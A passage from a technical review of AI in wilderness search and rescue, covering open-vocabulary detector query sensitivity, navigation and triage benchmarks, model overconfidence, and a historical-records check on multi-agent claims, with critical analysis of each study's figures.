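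Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested whether the operator's choice of words affects what an open-vocabulary detector finds. They placed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags in forests and filmed them with a handheld camera at about the height of a drone flying below the treetops. They combined this footage with an existing collection of images of people in forests to make a test set of 14,980 images. They ran four detectors on all of these images with queries for "person" alone, "person" plus one kind of belonging, and "person" plus all five.

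The main measure was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It is high when a detector finds most of the objects, draws boxes that fit them closely and gives its correct boxes higher scores than its false ones. The table shows the results for the query that named everything, before and after the researchers trained the detectors on forest images. It also shows how much the AP for people varied when the other words in the query changed.

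| Detector | People, before training | Belongings, before training | Belongings, after training | Change in people's AP with other query words, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 57.8 | 6.5 | 51.9 | 3.5 |
| GLIP | 56.8 | 4.5 | 49.3 | 2.9 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3 | 11.5 | 36.9 | 2.9 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 | 17.6 | 54.6 | 0.0 |

The low scores for belongings are the most worrying result for clue analysis. The untrained detectors drew boxes around most of the belongings, but gave those boxes such low scores that the real objects were mixed in with many false ones. A cut-off strict enough to keep the false boxes from the operator would also have removed many of the clues. Training on forest images helped a great deal, which is a strong argument for doing it before using a detector in a real search.

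A change of about three points for people understates the losses in practice, because a detector raises an alert only when its score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, adding other names to the query made untrained OmDet-Turbo miss up to 36 percent of the people it had found with "person" alone. After training, the worst loss was 2.3 percent. OWLv2 scores each name separately, so adding other names did not affect it, but before training it found nobody at that threshold.

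The choice of name mattered more. An operator looking for our hiker might type "hiker" instead of "person". With GLIP, that change cut the AP for people from 56.8 to 22.2, and the AP was still only 20.7 after training on forest images. For GroundingDINO, training lowered the AP for three of the six substitutes for "person" that the researchers tried. "Missing person" fell from 53.7 to 39.3, "body" from 54.5 to 42.1 and "victim" from 58.9 to 54.4. Before training on forest images, all four detectors did worse with "jacket" than with "clothes", though a witness is far more likely to mention a jacket.

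There is no simple rule for writing a better query. For untrained GroundingDINO, the AP for shoes was 22.8 when the query named only shoes and 6.8 when it named everything. After training, naming everything generally worked best, because the researchers had trained the detectors with that query. Naming everything also reduced false alarms. In 4,400 images without people, trained GroundingDINO reported a person 5,172 times when the query was "person" and 301 times when it also named the belongings. One explanation is that a detector with no other label available may label a jacket on the ground as a person. Search teams would probably be safest choosing and testing a few queries in advance and having operators use only those.

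Kim and colleagues did not test YOLO-World, so their figures do not apply directly to the Notre Dame pipeline. They also did not study whether detections help rescuers find anyone in a real search.

### Why later stages cannot recover a missed clue

The pipeline starts only when the detector sends it a frame. If the detector misses the backpack, the pipeline produces no caption, no relevance rating and no proposed task for the external check or the operator to examine. The backpack won't be on the list of rejected clues either, because it never became a candidate.

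Nobody has measured what share of the relevant clues in view this pipeline's detector finds, but suppose it is 60 percent and the relevance stage recognises 94 percent of those. Together they catch 56 percent. A perfect relevance stage would raise this only to 60 percent, while a detector that found 80 percent of the clues would raise it to 75 percent.

Other designs have the same weakness. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) describes a drone that uses a language model to rate how likely the target is to be near each object the drone has detected, and then searches around the most promising one. An object the drone has missed gets no rating, so the drone can't choose to search around it.

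A missed clue can also push the search away from the right place. The Notre Dame system lowers an area's probability after a search that finds neither a clue nor the person. The new probability is correct only if the system has a realistic estimate of how much the detector misses. In the earlier example, the valley's probability fell from 60 to 27 percent after an unsuccessful search with a 75 percent probability of detection. If the real probability of detection had been 40 percent, the valley should have fallen only to 47 percent, nearly level with the ridge, so a planner relying on the wrong figure would give up on the valley too easily.

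To find the backpack the detector missed, someone has to go back to the images. The system could store the video and, while the drones are still flying, run it through the detector again with different queries or through a second detector. A person could also review a sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing, to estimate how much it misses in that terrain and light.

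## Errors in navigation, search behaviour and judging urgency

Even if the detector finds the backpack and the captioner describes it correctly, a person or a model must still work out how to reach the stream, where to search next and how much time the hiker has left. Researchers have tested foundation models on all three judgements, and the results are much of the case against letting a model decide alone.

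### Routes, turns and exits

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models small maps made of text characters, which showed a start, a goal, obstacles and free cells. The model had to draw a route on the map and list its coordinates. An answer counted as correct only if the route reached the goal, avoided every obstacle, never moved diagonally and matched the listed coordinates, and the model left the rest of the map unchanged.

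Two more maps contained unknown cells, and the model had to choose whether to treat them as passable. The first map had a route to the goal that avoided these cells. On the second, every route crossed at least one, so a model that treated unknown cells as blocked could correctly answer that no route existed.

Two other tasks used only text. In one, a character facing north follows a list of turns, and the model works out which way the character ends up facing. In the other, a building is on fire, and the model chooses which of four directions the user should go. The hard version of this task adds that the user's important thesis materials are in the lab. Each model answered each question 100 times.

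| Correct answers in 100 runs | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map, easy | 80 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Complete map, normal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 93 |
| Complete map, hard | 0 | 100 | 0 | 73 |
| Unknown cells, with a way round | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Unknown cells, no way round | 0 | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Facing direction, easy | 94 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
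| Facing direction, normal | 66 | 82 | 72 | 100 |
| Facing direction, hard | 53 | 100 | 42 | 100 |
| Fire evacuation, easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fire evacuation, hard | 98 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

GPT-5 scored high on the maps, but each row comes from a single map or prompt repeated 100 times. The scores show how consistently a model handles that one map and are weak evidence of how it would do on others. Using a single map or prompt is probably why so many scores are exactly 0 or 100, and it may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the easy map than on the hard one.

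The 93 percent figure also doesn't show that GPT-5 changed how it treated unknown cells. On the first map that had them, it treated them as blocked in every run, which Han and colleagues call "a stable safety-first bias". On the second, it answered that no route existed in only 27 runs. If those count among its 93 correct answers, as the scoring implies, the other 66 went through an unknown cell, so GPT-5 usually dropped the cautious assumption when it left no route to the goal. The scoring accepts both answers, but for a drone an unknown cell might contain a power line. GPT-5's failures on this map included diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited.

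An ordinary route-finding program solves a map like this correctly every time, in a fraction of a second. These errors are a good reason to leave routing to such a program, but they don't rule out using a model for other parts of the search. Ordinary programs are less help when the input is a set of pictures. Han and colleagues showed 12 models five frames from a short journey and asked which way the camera had turned. GPT-5 answered correctly 64 percent of the time. The others scored between 37 and 53 percent, no better than guessing, and tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned. GPT-5 scored 92 percent when it had to choose which of two pictures filled a gap in the sequence.

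The researchers also asked GPT-4o and two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to plan a robot's route to the back of a building in a photograph. The models had to turn a ground-level view into an overhead map. Some routes ran through obstacles, and some never reached the back. The researchers give no success rates for this task, so the results don't show how often these mistakes occur.

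### What a model update can break

In the hard evacuation task, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to the exit in 67 runs, towards the documents in 32, and in one run to a server room that the scenario never mentioned. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single prompt. Han and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened safe behaviour the older model had learned, but they did not test this explanation.

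Suppose a search team using Gemini 2.0 Flash was deciding whether to upgrade. Upgrading would raise the average score over the ten rows of the table from 51 to 84 percent, but the newer model is wrong a third of the time on two tasks that the old one never got wrong. GPT-5, by contrast, did at least as well as GPT-4o on every row.

Before switching models, a team can check for new errors by running the new model several times on each of a set of decisions that the current model gets right. Ten runs would have a 98 percent chance of revealing an error as common as the evacuation mistake (1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). But the answer that sent the user to the server room came up only once in 100 runs, and a team would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that rare. The supplier would also have to let customers stay on the old version until they finish testing.

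### Searching a simulated wilderness

A route is only useful if it leads to the right place. *ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tests drones on the whole search. Its simulated landscapes, built from elevation data, cover a mountain trail, a desert, the summit of K2 and a stretch of coast. They contain missing people and clues such as tents, backpacks, clothing and campfires. The drone receives a description of the person's last known movements and has to report where the person is and which clues it has found. The 600 tasks are based on 60 moments from 12 incidents, with variations in weather, time of day and starting point.

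The study compared nine ways of steering the drone, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus wherever a method needed a multimodal language model. The table shows five of the nine. Half of the clue score is for reporting a clue in the right place, and half is for also naming it correctly.

| Method | People found | Clue score (0 to 100) | People found, weighted for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.7% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
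| Qwen3.5-Plus steers directly | 3.5% | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| Frontier exploration, with no language model | 8.2% | 3.4 | 2.1% |
| See, Point, Fly (the model picks a point in the image to fly to) | 8.8% | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| APEX (the model guides a program with a 3D map) | 13.9% | 4.1 | 0.9% |

When Qwen3.5-Plus chose the drone's moves itself, it did hardly better than chance and found almost nobody outside the simplest tasks, even though the searches did not require long flights. In half of the tasks, the missing people were on average within about 230 metres of the drone's starting point, a distance that a drone flying at five metres per second covers in 46 seconds.

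Some of the failures came from the detector. Every method used YOLO-World, which is also the detector in the Notre Dame pipeline, to report people and clues, so a drone could fly to the right place and still score nothing because the detector missed the person. Zhang and colleagues did not test the methods with perfect detection or report a score for human pilots, which makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from poor decisions about where to fly.

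The paper credits language models with a "clear advantage" in finding clues, because the four methods that combined Qwen3.5-Plus with a navigation system averaged 3.5 on the clue score, against 2.7 for two methods without a large language model. That comparison leaves out frontier exploration, an old technique that flies to the edge of the explored area. Frontier exploration scored 3.4 on clues and found 8.2 percent of the people, while the four language-model methods found an average of 8.8 percent. APEX did better than that, but on this evidence understanding what a clue means added very little to most searches.

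The last column of the table multiplies the share of people found by the share of the allowed time left. For APEX, the drop from 13.9 to 0.9 means its successful searches ended with only about 6 percent of the time remaining. Zhang and colleagues explain that APEX and See, Point, Fly cannot detect when a search for several people is complete, so they keep flying.

Crashes were another common failure. The overall score in ESARBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

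score = 0.1 × safe + found × (0.3 + 0.3 × time left) + 0.3 × clues

where "safe" is 1 if the drone completes the mission safely and 0 if it doesn't. APEX scored 13.5 percent. If "time left" means the same as in the table, its finds and clues account for 5.7 of those points and safe flying for the other 7.8, which implies that it completed about 78 percent of its missions safely. The same calculation gives about 60 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus steering directly. A drone that hovered safely and found nothing would presumably score 10 percent, more than five of the nine methods did.

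### Letting a program keep the map

Another test had a much better result. *SkySearcher* (Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that found its target object in 81 percent of 107 simulated searches. The best of three competing methods, called "See, Point, Fly", succeeded in 22.5 percent. SkySearcher's main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, is small enough to run on the drone.

Before the flight, a larger language model takes a request such as "find the rowing boat in the lake" and lists the target, some related cues (lake, shore, dock) and how far the target is likely to be from each cue. During the flight, the small model only draws boxes around the target and the cues and checks possible finds. A conventional program keeps a map of where the target could be and raises the probability at the expected distance from each cue. Each time the drone looks at an area without seeing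 the target, the program multiplies that area's probability by 0.9 and rescales the map. This is the same update as for the valley and the ridge, with a 10 percent probability of detection per look.

The program then chooses the next viewpoint by weighing what the drone could learn there against the distance it would have to fly. It favours views of unseen ground, of ground that the map rates as more likely than average to contain the target, and of likely ground from a new angle. Using only the first criterion, SkySearcher found 30 percent of the objects. Adding either of the others raised this to just over half, and using all three raised it to 81 percent. When the model reports the target, the drone flies closer and queries the model again. In one search, the model mistook a truck's tyres for a bicycle, and the second check corrected the error.

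SkySearcher's 81 percent is not directly comparable with the 14 percent in ESARBench, because its tasks were much easier. One request was to find "the bicycle along the driveway of the house in front of the porch", but coordinators don't have such a precise location for a missing hiker. Most of the scenes were also built-up areas, where roads and houses give the model many cues. Two methods appear in both studies and roughly indicate the difference in difficulty. See, Point, Fly fell from 22.5 percent in the SkySearcher test to 8.8 percent in ESARBench, and VLFM, which uses image-text matching to rank places to explore, fell from 14.0 to 9.1 percent. If SkySearcher's success fell in the same proportions, it would be between 32 and 53 percent, still far higher than APEX's. This estimate is crude because the two studies also used different models with See, Point, Fly.

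Vianello and colleagues report one real flight, over an area of 22 by 20 metres, with the target about 12 metres from the start. They flew the drone at five metres so that it wouldn't see the target immediately. A human pilot flew it to each viewpoint the program suggested, and the system located the target to within a metre. The flight shows that the software runs on a drone's computer, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the method would search a valley.

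### Judging how urgent a case is

Before any drone takes off, the coordinator has to decide whether the case can wait until morning. Medicine offers a large test of a similar judgement. In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues asked the tool how soon patients needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). It had to choose one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

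A study published in *Nature Medicine* in February tested how an AI tool judged the urgency of medical cases. Doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (52 percent) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The tool also gave too urgent an answer in 65 percent of clear cases in which the patient could safely stay at home.

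The 52 percent error rate comes from only two illnesses. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that 28 of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack and the other five diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers later tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, the error rate is 17 percent. Both figures depend on which cases the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate for emergencies in general.

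The asthma answers are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times, which only partly helped. The tool picked up a blood reading that pointed to failing breathing but reassured the patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the tool often identified the danger in its explanation but reassured the patient anyway. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it identifies obvious emergencies but misses those that are still developing. Many searches begin at that earlier stage. A hiker who sounded cheerful on the phone at five o'clock may be in serious trouble by midnight if they left their coat in the car and snow is coming.

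A companion playing down the symptoms had a significant effect only in borderline cases, in which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In these cases, the tool departed from its usual answer 8 times in 240 without such a remark and 32 times in 240 with one. The published odds ratio of 11.7 makes the effect look larger than this fourfold rise because it compares answers within the same case. Of the 40 changed answers, only 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lower acceptable level. The result suggests that a relative who says the hiker "is always late" could change a model's answer when the case is a close call, but it does not show that the remark would make the model dismiss an emergency.

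### Objections to the triage test, and a rerun

In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, one reviewer objected that real patients don't write such orderly prompts or ask for a single-letter answer. The reviewer also pointed out that if the 16 conditions hardly change the answers, 960 answers are not 960 separate tests. OpenAI responded, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, that people are meant to use the tool in a continuing conversation.

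Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients give less complete information, so the tool would probably do no better in practice. Some evidence supports them. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model triaged well by itself but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others retold the same facts the way a patient might. The models answered either with a letter or in their own words, and two language models converted the free answers into letters.

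| Wording and type of answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84% | 21% |

The emergency column covers only four vignettes, the same ones behind the 52 percent. Most of the rise to 50 percent comes from how the answers were scored. The free answers typically told the patient to get seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar test came back high, and the converters counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60 percent of the free answers to the patient's wording depended on something the model had not been told, so a test with one message and one reply covers only the first half of a conversation.

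The answer format doesn't always change the score in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger rerun.

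The objection to the triage test's format is strong for a chatbot but weaker for a search system, because a pipeline like Notre Dame's has much the same format. It sends the model one message, allows no questions and requires an answer from a fixed list. If models do better when they can ask for a missing fact, designers should add an option such as "ask the relative" to the list.

The other complaint, that a cheap consumer product is a poor guide to the best models, matters less than one might expect. The study log of Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, yet on the 60 vignettes without variations it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the six newer models. It got one of the four emergencies wrong, an error rate of 25 percent against the newer models' 17 percent, but four answers are far too few for a comparison.

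### Where newer models have improved

In the map, evacuation and triage tests, the models did best when the input made the deciding fact obvious. They had more trouble when they had to infer something unstated, such as how an asthma attack would develop, or when a detail like the thesis materials competed with the main goal. The wrong answers were often fluent and plausible, and the models' stated confidence was little help in spotting them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for instance, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they underestimated.

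Newer models have clearly improved on some of these tasks. GPT-4o failed every run on four of the five maps, and a year later GPT-5 solved three of those four every time and the other in 93 percent of runs. With the original triage format, the six models from the rerun sent every patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to the emergency department, whereas ChatGPT Health had missed 5 of 32. But they sent the asthma patient there in just 4 of 12 runs when the vignette gave only symptoms and history. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient needed to go there, so part of this apparent failure may reflect disagreement among doctors.

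None of these tests included a model from the second half of 2026, and current models would probably score higher on most of them. For search behaviour, though, the system's design seems to matter at least as much as the model. Qwen3.5-Plus found hardly anyone when it steered the drone itself. SkySearcher did well on its easier task with a much smaller model, because a conventional program recorded where the drone had looked and chose where it should look next.

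## Checking a model's claims against records of past searches

The easiest way for a search system to check a foundation model's answer is to ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question several times, or tell it to review the answer. This takes seconds and needs no outside data. But a model that has misread a photograph of a backpack may well make the same mistake again, because neither its training nor the photograph has changed.

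### How sure the model says it is

A model's stated confidence helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Each of three models did the tasks, and another copy of the same model then estimated the chance that the result was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex had an actual success rate of 35 percent and an estimated rate of 73 percent. The actual and estimated rates were 27 and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 22 and 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

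A system could correct for the models' exaggeration by subtracting it if the amount were always the same. The bigger problem was that the models gave failures nearly the same estimates as successes. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the success higher 58 percent of the time, Claude 55 percent and Gemini 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Some models do much better on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated probability of 25 percent each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both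 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score despite being one of the newest models.

Larger models generally had better scores than smaller ones from the same family, which is a disadvantage for systems that need a small model to run on a drone. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted their success before starting command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

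The newest models are also better at admitting ignorance. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4 percent of the questions it failed to get right, and declined to answer or gave a partial answer to the rest. Admitting ignorance is less useful in a search, because nobody knows where the hiker is and the coordinator needs a realistic probability.

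A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable when the picture is poor. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on identifying dishes in photographs. When the pictures were severely darkened, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while its average stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87 percent. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which developers can read in open models, exposed errors far better than its stated confidence in most conditions, but they also failed on the severely darkened pictures. A drone flying at dusk therefore needs an ordinary program that measures image quality before the picture reaches the model. Photographs of food differ greatly from photographs of forests, though, and larger models may cope better.

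### Asking again

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and trusting the answer only if it stays the same. It would have caught the contradictory answers about the blue bicycle, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are. The study took questions that a model had answered wrongly, asked each one 15 more times, and called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. A check based on disagreement between samples told correct answers from varying errors 82 to 92 percent of the time, but from self-consistent errors only 36 to 54 percent of the time, no better than chance. This failure is almost inevitable,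 since the samples all agree. It is more worrying that larger models did not make fewer self-consistent errors, though the study used models from 2024 and should be repeated on current ones.

Self-review is a limited check because a model can often see an error in somebody else's work but is less likely to correct the same error in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier answer. For 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5 percent lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a smaller gap of 41.4 percent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar bias in confidence. Six open models rated their confidence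 in an answer 16 to 27 points higher on average when it appeared as their own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

This suggests that hiding who wrote an answer could help a model find errors in it, but models still miss most of the errors they really made. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes doing the review in a new session, so that the model treats the answer as outside input. In Tsui's experiments, adding the word "Wait" after a planted error closed 89 percent of the gap. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4 to 11 percent. A model that couldn't work out the right answer the first time often can't recognise that its answer is wrong.

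*AI-Enhanced Rescue Drone with Multi-Modal Vision and Cognitive Agentic Architecture* (Gaitan, Batinas and Ursu, 2025) describes a rescue system that reviews its own work, using Gemma 3n, a small Google model, to check whether its modules' conclusions are consistent. In the test, a person had been sitting in a dangerous area off the marked trails for more than two minutes, and the researchers made the risk module rate the danger at 1 out of 10. Gemma 3n detected the contradiction and triggered a new assessment, which added about four seconds. Because the test used a single, obvious planted error, and given Tsui's results, it is weak evidence of how often the system would catch its own mistakes.

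The wording of the request can help. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct, the share of failures it rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct fell from 72 to 45 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex simply lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for bad work, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

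### Asking a different model

Another model might not make the same errors as the first. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6 percent of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B. However, the more recent *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to share errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides when they vote on which of two answers is better. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

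n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Ten votes from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4. With an error rate of about 8 percent each, a correlation that high means that when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. Choosing models from different companies made little difference.

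A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must then be wrong. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, comparing two models flags no error when they agree, even if both are wrong. Catching a shared error requires evidence that did not come from a language model.

### Comparing a claim with 12,000 past cases

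*Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* (Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, 2026) takes that evidence from the international database of search incidents. Tan and Kurfess's group includes researchers at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) and members of two sheriffs' search teams. Its system uses several software agents to process weather, photographs, witness interviews and other inputs. The check runs after the agents finish and before the coordinator sees their advice.

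It covers two kinds of claim, which are the terrain where the person is likely to be and the person's likely condition, such as well, injured or dead. A language model extracts each claim from the agents' output, along with the agent's stated confidence, and a program looks up how often the claim was true in about 12,000 past cases. For terrain, the historical rate is a simple conditional probability:

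P(terrain | type of person) = cases of that type found in that terrain ÷ all cases of that type

Of 1,247 people with dementia, for example, 67 percent were in flat terrain and 8 percent in mountainous terrain. The program can also take the scenario into account when it checks a person's condition. Among people with dementia missing in rural areas, 62 percent were "well." The researchers use a rate only if it is based on at least 30 cases, which leaves 37 types of person and 39 combinations of person and scenario.

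The program then looks for two kinds of anomaly. Write *p* for the historical rate and *c* for the agent's stated confidence. A claim is improbable if p is below 0.15, and its severity is

1 − p ÷ 0.15

If the claim isn't improbable, the program tests for overconfidence, which means that c exceeds p by more than 0.40. The severity is then

(c − p) ÷ 0.40

The printed algorithm applies these rules in order:

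1. If the records contain no matching entry, the claim is a "candidate", meaning plausible but uncertain.
2. If the severity is 0.70 or more, reject the claim.
3. If p is at least 0.70 and there is no anomaly, accept it.
4. If p is at least 0.50, flag it for a person to review.
5. Otherwise, the claim is a "candidate".

The lookup is extremely cheap. The program checked 200 claims in under three milliseconds.

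### Tracing the dementia case

In the researchers' main example, a 72-year-old with dementia has gone missing from a rural care facility. The terrain agent predicts mountainous terrain with a confidence of 0.85, but the historical rate is 0.08. Since 0.08 is below 0.15, the claim counts as improbable, with a severity of 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.15 = 0.47. The severity is too low for the claim to be rejected, and the historical rate is too low for it to be accepted or flagged, so the algorithm returns "candidate". Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, however, report "flag".

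The claim is also overconfident, with a gap of 0.77 between confidence and rate, but the algorithm stops at the first anomaly and never runs that test. The test would have given a severity of 0.77 ÷ 0.40 = 1.9, and the algorithm would have rejected the claim. Every overconfidence anomaly leads to rejection, because the gap must exceed 0.40 to count, and dividing it by 0.40 therefore always gives a severity above 1, which is over the 0.70 limit.

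This has an odd consequence. Another of the printed examples is a claim that a missing hunter is injured, with a confidence of 0.72 and a historical rate of 0.23. The rate is nearly three times that of the dementia claim, and the agent is less confident. Yet the severity is 0.49 ÷ 0.40 = 1.2, and the algorithm rejects the claim. The researchers again list it as "flag", and note that it was correct. For an agent with a confidence of 0.85, the rules give these outcomes:

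| Share of past cases that match the claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4.5% or less | Reject |
| More than 4.5%, less than 15% | Candidate |
| 15% to just under 45% | Reject |
| 45% to just under 50% | Candidate |
| 50% to just under 70% | Flag |
| 70% or more | Accept |

Stronger support from the records can therefore move a claim from "candidate" to "reject". Running both tests and using the higher severity would prevent this.

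The acceptance rule doesn't match the examples either. The researchers list two claims with rates of 0.67 and 0.62 as accepted, although the algorithm requires 0.70. The printed rule would flag even the correct answer in the dementia case, flat terrain, rather than accept it, because its rate is 0.67. The experiments may have used a different version of the algorithm from the printed one. The team has published its code, and anyone who wants to use the method should test it on cases like these first.

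### How well the check worked

Tan, Kurfess and colleagues held back a fifth of the records and used them to create 100 test scenarios with two claims each. They ran the scenarios five times. Accepted precision is the share of accepted claims that were correct, and coverage is the share of all claims that the check accepted.

| Method | Accepted precision | Coverage | Rejected claims that were wrong |
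|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 51.6% | 100% | – |
| Stated confidence of at least 0.50 or 0.70 | 51.6% | 100% | – |
| Stated confidence of at least 0.85 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 49.1% |
| Stated confidence of at least 0.90 | 53.9% | 25.5% | 49.2% |
| Repeated sampling (approximated) | 51.1% | 96.6% | 16.7% |
| Historical rate of at least 0.50 | 63.0% | 70.7% | 82.6% |
| Historical records without the anomaly tests | 65.3% | 54.5% | 53.0% |
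| Full check | 71.0% | 46.3% | 58.8% |

The full check raised precision by 19.4 points, but 29 percent of the claims it accepted were still false. Out of 100 claims, it accepted 46, of which about 13 were wrong. The anomaly tests contributed 5.7 points of the gain, but precision varied by about 5 points between runs, so their real contribution could be much smaller or larger. The exact thresholds seem to matter less, since other settings the researchers tried gave an accuracy between 66 and 70 percent.

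Rejection was much less reliable than acceptance. When the full check rejected a claim, it was right 58.8 percent of the time. Rejecting claims at random would be right about half the time, since 48.4 percent of all claims were wrong. If a coordinator ignored every rejected claim, about two in five of those claims would be correct.

The simpler rule in the sixth row rejects any claim supported by fewer than half of past cases, and 82.6 percent of its rejections were correct. It rejected 29.3 percent of claims, the same share that had no matching entry in the records. If these were the same claims, the ones the full check labels "candidate" were the least reliable, and coordinators should read that label as a warning.

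The full check's rejection rate is also unclear. It is 9.9 percent in the main results but 33.0 percent in a separate breakdown of 400 claims, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

Filtering claims by the agents' stated confidence failed almost completely. The agents mostly stated confidence between 0.75 and 0.95 whether they were right or wrong, so a threshold of 0.70 removed no claims. A threshold of 0.90 removed three-quarters of the claims and produced a gain of 2.3 points.

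That result needs some caution, because the researchers used simulated agent outputs and had not yet tested the check on live output from their system. The confidence scores may therefore partly reflect how they ran the simulation. They describe the agents as based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a well-calibrated model from 2026 could make a confidence threshold more useful. The row for repeated sampling is weaker still. To avoid asking the model several times, the researchers used its stated confidence as a substitute for how often its answers would agree. The 51.1 percent is therefore another result about stated confidence, and the work on self-consistent errors is better evidence on repeated sampling.

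The abstract describes the 71.0 percent as the accuracy of coordinators who follow the system's recommendations, but no coordinators took part.

### What an accepted claim adds

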